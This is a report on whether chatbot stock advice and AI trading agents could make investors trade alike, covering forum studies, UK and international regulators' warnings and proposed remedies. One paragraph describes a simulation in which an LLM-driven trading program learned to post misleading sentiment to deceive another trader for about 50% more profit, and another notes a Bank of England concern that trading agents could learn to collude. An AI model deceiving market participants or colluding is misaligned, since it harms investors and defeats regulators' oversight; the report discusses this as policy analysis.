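Bullish posts preceded below-average returns over the next five days, and bearish posts preceded above-average ones. On average, users were wrong by 1.9 percentage points. This error was 2.3 points for users who had seen only one side of the argument in the previous month and about one point smaller for those who had seen both sides equally.

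When social media reinforces investors' existing views, the effect on prices depends on how evenly those views were divided to begin with, as it does with a chatbot that confirms its users' views. Cookson and colleagues found higher trading volume when information was more divided, which suggests that bulls and bears were trading with each other. But about 80% of the labelled posts on StockTwits were bullish, so reinforcing existing views there would probably create more eager buyers than sellers.

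### AI-written posts on two forums

*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-written posts on Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets from December 2022 to December 2024. Seeking Alpha pays authors for investment articles and has editors review each one before publication, while WallStreetBets publishes posts immediately.

The researchers used GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It was 98% accurate in their own test and flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms are probably rare. By its estimates, AI content on Seeking Alpha peaked at 13.7% in late 2023 and fell to about 3% after the site banned it. On WallStreetBets it reached about 7% by the end of 2024.

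| After AI-written content appeared | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' comments | Disagreed about 10% less | Matched the post's tone two to three times as closely |
| Retail orders | Predicted returns better | No clear change |
| Trading volume | No clear change | Higher |
| Volatility | No clear change | Higher, but only weakly significant |
| Odds of an extreme one-day price rise | 28% lower, but only weakly significant | 44% higher |

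On Seeking Alpha, authors were 22% more likely to use AI when writing about a company they hadn't covered in the past six months, which suggests they used it for research. Returns in the week after a clearly positive AI-written article were about 0.35 percentage points higher than after a similar human-written one, and prices didn't fall back the following week. AI apparently made readers' views more alike, but also more accurate.

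Hirshleifer and colleagues reported in a 2026 version of their paper that AI use on WallStreetBets was 44% to 55% higher after retail investors had bought a stock heavily. AI-assisted posts were also more emotional. These findings suggest that people used AI to promote stocks that were already popular.

It's hard to tell whether the AI posts caused the volatility that followed them, because heavy buying could have led people to write the posts and also caused the volatility. Human-written posts weren't followed by more extreme price rises, so a busy forum alone doesn't explain the result. Still, the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the people who choose to use it. It also can't separate the effect of Seeking Alpha's editors from the effect of its wealthier and more experienced readers.

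### When influencers repost chatbot answers

Social media could make the stock picks people get from chatbots more alike, and closer together in time, than when people use chatbots in private. Ten users who ask for a promising small company may get several different names on different days. If an influencer asks once and posts the answer, followers see the same name within hours.

Suppose an influencer has 200,000 followers and 2% of them each buy $500 of the recommended stock that day, for a total of $2 million. If the company's shares trade $50 million a day and have a daily volatility of 4%, the square-root rule predicts a rise of about 0.8%. If the same 4,000 people had asked the chatbot privately and bought on different days over a year, their orders would average $8,000 a day, far too little to move the price noticeably.

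The rise could then reinforce itself by attracting more posts and news coverage. A chatbot that searches the web would find these, and its next answers would become more favourable. Influencers would post those answers too, and more people would buy.

There is some evidence for the separate steps, including the WallStreetBets results and the link between media coverage and chatbots' picks in Carlin's audit.

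Models also tend to agree with opinions in the text they receive. *Fin-Bias* (2026) compared models' investment ratings with those of human analysts. Agreement rose when the text included the analyst's rating, with many models averaging above 90% agreement. However, commercial models such as GPT-5 often scored between the mid-80s and low 90s even without the rating, probably because the rest of the analyst's report supported the same conclusion. A chatbot might also give a Reddit post less weight than a professional's rating, which is more credible.

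Someone could exploit this loop. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled an LLM that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader that traded on the feed's sentiment, which raised the program's profit by about 50%. In another simulation, with up to 1,000 AI investors, optimistic beliefs spread until they produced a bubble.

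No published study seems to have traced the whole loop in a real market, in which a chatbot's answer leads to a post, the post leads followers to place orders, and those orders influence the chatbot's next answer. The loop could also break if followers ignore the post, professional investors sell as the price rises, or the chatbot finds an article warning that the stock is overpriced.

### Visible crowds and private chats

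Other investors can bet against a herd they can see. While Robinhood published its customer counts, anyone could watch a herd form, and Barber and colleagues found that short selling increased markedly around herding episodes. Robinhood stopped publishing the counts five months before GameStop's price soared.

Private chats are harder to watch. A fund can ask a chatbot which stocks it recommends, but it can't see how many other people have asked or how many of them will buy. So the fund may know which way the crowd will trade, but not whether to expect $2 million of orders or $200 million. That makes betting against chatbot users riskier, because the outcome depends on the size of their trades as well as the direction.

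However, visibility also helps a crowd grow, because an informational cascade can begin when people see others buying. GameStop's buyers could see one another's enthusiasm and knew that hedge funds had bet against the company, which gave them a target. Private chatbot users can't recruit each other this way unless they share their answers.

Barber and colleagues found 73% of the same herding episodes without using Robinhood's data, by searching general US trading records for unusually heavy and one-sided retail buying. Regulators and rival investors could use this method to spot a herd of chatbot users, but it wouldn't show whether the buyers had followed a chatbot, a Reddit post or the news. Finding that out would require matching people's orders with their chats, as Baldinger did for Mezzi's customers.

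## What financial authorities have concluded and proposed

Financial authorities have warned since at least 2024 that AI could make investors trade alike, but none of their main reports shows that this has happened. Most of the warnings are about banks, funds and their trading programs. Private investors who ask a chatbot what to buy come up mainly in work on consumer protection, which focuses on the risk of bad advice to individuals rather than the risk of many people getting the same advice.

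The reports contain little direct evidence on the four links. Surveys of firms show how many depend on the same suppliers, which is relevant to the first link, similar advice. Central banks have begun to simulate how AI traders' orders could move prices, which is the fourth link. The reports cover uptake among private investors only through surveys of attitudes, and they contain almost nothing on timing.

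### What the warnings rest on

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reviewed the financial industry's use of AI in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its main warning, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, is that widespread use of common models and data sources "could lead to increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing", as quoted by Investment Executive.

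For a follow-up report in October 2025, the FSB surveyed its members, interviewed some of them and consulted outsiders, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). The FSB had named market correlations as a risk a year earlier, and it now listed them among the risks that are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are scarce, as Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported. The authorities also had no common definition of AI, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption*.

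The FSB has since agreed on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI, which it announced in *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*. These practices are for institutions such as banks and funds, so they don't cover a private investor who uses a general chatbot.

Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues (2024) interviewed market participants and examined some trading data for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that AI could make markets more efficient, but also faster and more volatile under stress if many models respond to a shock in the same way. They found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Faster turnover gives the funds more chances to trade together, but doesn't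 show that they do.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms using similar models and data could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also thought more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. The committee stressed a "high degree of uncertainty", according to MLex's *AI faces closer scrutiny from Bank of England* (2025), and planned to build up its monitoring.

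These warnings are not all independent. The FSB's 2025 report took its list of risks from its 2024 report. An institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, summarised the same 2024 report in *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025). A sentence about correlated trading that appears in all three is therefore a single judgement repeated.

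Fewer authorities have gathered new data. ESMA searched European funds' documents and found few funds that advertise their use of AI. Researchers at the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank ran experiments with AI agents. None of these studies measured orders that real investors placed on a chatbot's advice.

### How far UK firms let AI trade

The best official data on firms come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK. They published it as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The main results appear in 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report:

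| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI agents | 80% |
| Firms that give agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
| Firms that expect agents to carry out trades within a year | Under 10% |
| Most important AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 53% |
| Reported cloud and computing relationships that are with three suppliers | 79% |
| Firms that say they understand their outside suppliers' systems in depth | 24% |

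Only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire, and they reported on themselves, but the gap between 80% and 2% is too large to be sampling error. According to the same article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also don't let AI decide trades by itself. Professional firms are therefore more cautious with agents than Robinhood, which offers them to all its customers.

Human approval doesn't rule out herding, though. If analysts at 20 funds ask the same model about a company and then place the orders themselves, none of the funds counts as giving AI much autonomy, but their trades could still be similar.

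The figures on suppliers mostly concern the risk of a shared outage, not herding. If three companies provide most of the computing power, a fault at one of them could stop many firms from working at the same time. But two banks that rent servers from the same company can still use them to reach opposite conclusions about a stock.

### Herding, AI shares and cyberattacks

Officials often mention several AI risks together, and headlines tend to merge them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from late November, covers at least three of these risks.

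One risk is the price and financing of AI companies. Investors have repeatedly changed their minds about these companies' future profits, and the companies increasingly finance one another in ways that outsiders struggle to follow. This risk would exist even if nobody used chatbots for investment advice, but it overlaps with herding in that chatbots asked for winning stocks favour technology companies. People who followed them would therefore lose more than most if AI shares crashed.

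The Bank also says that cyber and operational risk has become more prominent as AI agents improve. An attack could shut down a broker or payment system regardless of what investors believed.

Herding is the third. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, had said that agents which react alike to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis, but that investors so far used AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research (华尔街见闻, *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*).

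In the same November report, the Bank also discusses government bonds, a market where many hedge funds use borrowed money and pursue similar strategies. The Bank's market contacts suggest that the funds' selling helped push up French borrowing costs. The Bank has no comparable example for AI agents, only a scenario.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, is also concerned that trading agents might learn to collude, for example by each holding back from competing on price (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion and herding need different remedies because colluding agents profit from their pattern of trading and have a reason to continue, while agents that herd into a bad stock lose money and have a reason to stop.

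### Who regulates a chatbot's tip

In the UK, a firm needs the FCA's authorisation to give regulated investment advice, which means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, but not to give general information. Chatbots make the two hard to tell apart, because a user can type in their salary, debts and retirement plans and get the name of a fund in reply.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change personal finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on meetings, consumer research and 140 written submissions. About 26% of people trusted general chatbots for financial advice, while 9% used traditional advisers. Mills warned that firms using similar models for investment recommendations could amplify market movements. That warning was a judgement, and the consumer research covered what people think and intend without tracking their trades.

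Mills recommended that the FCA review general chatbots' role within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. In the longer run, Mills wanted the FCA to seek stronger powers over companies outside its remit.

When the FCA responded in October, it was working six of the seven recommendations into existing projects, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). It considers general chatbots outside its remit, but tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within it. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the speech that set out the response, Rusu (2026) asked AI companies to add clear disclaimers but gave no deadline. Three days later, another FCA official ruled out asking for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on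 AI* (2026).

In an opinion piece, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the lawyer Fatchett (2026) argued that the FCA's reading of the law "deserves serious scrutiny". In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

In November the FCA addressed AI agents. Technology companies could come under its rules once their products arrange loans, make payments or take investment decisions for customers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). An agent that buys a stock for one person could therefore fall under the rules, while a chatbot that tells a million people to buy the same stock could stay outside them. This makes sense for protecting customers, because an agent can spend their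 money, but as a way of limiting herding it leaves out the larger group of people who only receive advice.

### Stopping the trades

No authority seems to have adopted a rule aimed specifically at herding by AI users, but officials and researchers have suggested several measures. The most familiar is a trading halt, or circuit breaker, which pauses a market after a large fall. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7%, except late in the trading day. Abbas and colleagues recommended checking whether such rules suit AI-driven trading.

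The Bank of England, the BIS and Germany's central bank are studying whether AI agents herd and whether circuit breakers or "kill switches" would help, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). A kill switch could cut off AI traders while letting everyone else keep trading.

Both tools act on the third link, by breaking up orders that arrive together, and on the fourth, by giving buyers time to notice that a price is too low. A halt does little harm on a normal day. In a crisis it keeps people who need cash from selling, and an expected halt gives investors a reason to sell early, as Chile's daily limit on pension transfers did.

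A kill switch for AI trading agents could make a crash worse. Suppose other investors are selling $10 million more of a stock than they are buying. If the agents are selling another $3 million, switching them off cuts net sales from $13 million to $10 million. But if the agents are buying $3 million to maintain a fixed mix of assets, switching them off raises net sales from $7 million to $10 million. An official would need to know which way the agents were trading before switching them off.

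Halts would do nothing about a herd that gathers over months, as Morningstar's did before 2002.

### Finding out who uses what

Better data would show whether the four links hold, though it would not break any of them. The simplest form of this data is a register of which models each firm uses, and the UK survey is a start.

Regulators would learn little about trading from a list of model names, however. In the tests of leading models, errors were about as correlated between different companies' models as between versions of Gemini, so a market with five suppliers could look diverse on the register and still behave much like a market with one. Two users of the same model may also get different answers because they ask different questions.

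Labelling orders would be more useful. A broker already knows which orders come from an AI agent and could record which model the agent runs on. A regulator could then compare the order imbalances of agents that run on different models. This would test whether agents place similar orders, whether they do so at the same time and, with price data, whether those orders move prices. Labelling would mostly add administrative work, although records linking people's orders to their software would need protection.

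Labels would miss orders that people place by hand after reading a chatbot's answer. To monitor that advice, regulators could copy the academic audits and ask the main chatbots the same few hundred questions every week, which would require no new legal powers. Publishing the answers would help arbitrageurs bet against bad tips, but it would also help traders buy before users do, as other investors seem to have done in Chile.

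### Rehearsing a crash

According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that the Bank was simulating how AI agents could worsen a financial crisis by herding. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied.

Such a test mostly concerns the fourth link, because the people who run it have to assume the other three. Suppose AI users own $10 million of shares in a small company whose stock trades $50 million a day with a daily volatility of 4%. The square-root rule predicts that the price will fall by about 0.6% if they sell a tenth of their holding in one day, and by about 1.3% if they sell half. The result depends on the fraction sold, which nobody has measured in a real sell-off.

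Simulations with real models instead of assumed fractions would help, but the Bank would have to repeat them after every major model release, since a new version can trade very differently. The main drawback of a stress test is false confidence if the market passes.

Breeden's letter, quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, also raised the more ambitious idea that developers could design agents' goals to take account of "public policy objectives". An agent might, for instance, avoid selling into a falling market. That would weaken the third link, but the customer could lose money. If a company's factory burns down and its share price falls from $20 to $12, an agent that waits for calm sells at $12 when it could have sold at $18. Few people would knowingly choose such an agent, and a broker that supplied one could be failing in its duty to its customers.

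### Using more suppliers

Authorities could also limit how much firms depend on one AI company. The UK already has a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can require these suppliers to map their dependencies, plan for breakdowns and test those plans. The regime is well suited to outages and to faulty updates that corrupt a model's answers everywhere it is used.

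A limit on market share would do less to reduce herding. In the earlier example, giving every user a different model cut the typical net flow only from $50 million to $38 million, which reduces the price move by about 13% under the square-root rule. No real limit could spread users that widely, so the benefit would be smaller.

A limit harms the people it pushes from a better model to a worse one. Accuracy does more than variety to prevent shared mistakes, so the limit could give users worse advice and increase the total number of errors in the market.

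### Treating chatbots as advisers

If advice rules covered general chatbots, their providers would have to make sure recommendations suited each user. This would act on the first link by changing what chatbots recommend. Disclaimers, which the FCA has asked for, act on the second link by making people less likely to follow the advice. They are cheap, but they don't make the advice better or more varied.

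Suitability rules would probably make AI investment advice more similar, but they could also reduce the damage from herding. A cautious company would steer nearly everyone towards broad funds, because recommending them carries little legal risk. These funds spread money over many companies, so herding into them would disrupt prices less.

The UK's new category of "targeted support" shows how regulation can standardise advice. It lets authorised firms make one recommendation to a group of customers with common characteristics, without the full process of personal advice. Mills points out that chatbots can already be more personal than this. If AI companies had to use the same format, users who now get different answers could be grouped together and given the same recommendation.

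The largest drawback is that some people would no longer get advice. Chile required mass advisers to register and put up capital, and the firm that had caused the trouble closed. OpenAI or Google would survive such a rule, but could decide that answering questions about pensions isn't worth the legal risk. Some of their users would then go to a human adviser, but only 9% of UK consumers have one, so more would probably go without advice or ask an influencer, whose followers all see the same tip at the same time.

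### Varying the answers on purpose

A chatbot company could make its users' trades less similar by giving them different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot's users would otherwise put $5 million in one day into the small company above, raising its share price by about 1.3%. If the chatbot instead named one of ten similar companies at random to each user, each company would get about $500,000 and its share price would rise by about 0.4%.

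Whether varying the advice harms users depends on how good the original answer was. In Carlin's audit, the chatbots' picks did not measurably beat comparable stocks, so a user who gets the fourth name on the list instead of the first probably loses nothing. But a chatbot that told some savers to skip the diversified fund for the sake of variety would give them worse advice to protect other investors. Recommending different funds that track the same index would not hurt users, but it would not reduce herding either, because the funds all buy the same shares.

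The list itself also has to be varied. A list of ten chip makers chosen at random would spread the orders between companies but still push up share prices across the industry.

Varying order times would be cheaper for the customer. An agent that invests a monthly sum could pick a random moment within the week. If shares are expected to return 6% a year more than cash, waiting half a week costs about 0.06% on average, or 29 cents on a $500 order. The price might move in the meantime, but the change is about as likely to help the customer as to hurt. This weakens the third link, even if every customer uses the same model and gets the same advice. It suits regular saving and rebalancing, but someone who wants to sell after bad news would be right to refuse the delay.

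### Acting now or waiting

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI, according to *AI and the FCA*, its guidance for firms. It argues that its existing rules already cover many of the risks and that detailed rules would fit badly with a technology that changes so fast. A rule written in 2023 for chatbots that only answer questions might not cover today's agents, which can place orders. The evidence on herding also gives some support for waiting. Studies of ChatGPT outages show only weak signs of herding, Robinhood's agent accounts hold about 0.06% of the money on its platform, and the savings advice that chatbots give is mostly sound.

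One reason to act is that AI use can grow faster than regulators can change the rules. Robinhood's agent accounts more than doubled between early July and late September. Herding also imposes some of its costs on people who didn't take part, as it did on Chilean savers who ignored the emails, so users' own caution is not enough protection. Officials who wait for proof may also wait a long time, because they don't collect the data needed to establish it.

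These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because some remedies would harm users much less than others. Restricting what chatbots may say could deprive millions of people of useful advice, and there is too little evidence that their advice harms the market to justify that. Recording agents' orders and auditing chatbots' answers would leave that advice available. Neither can be done later, because AI companies retire old models. If nobody keeps a record of what chatbots recommended this month, investigators of a future crash will have no way to find out.
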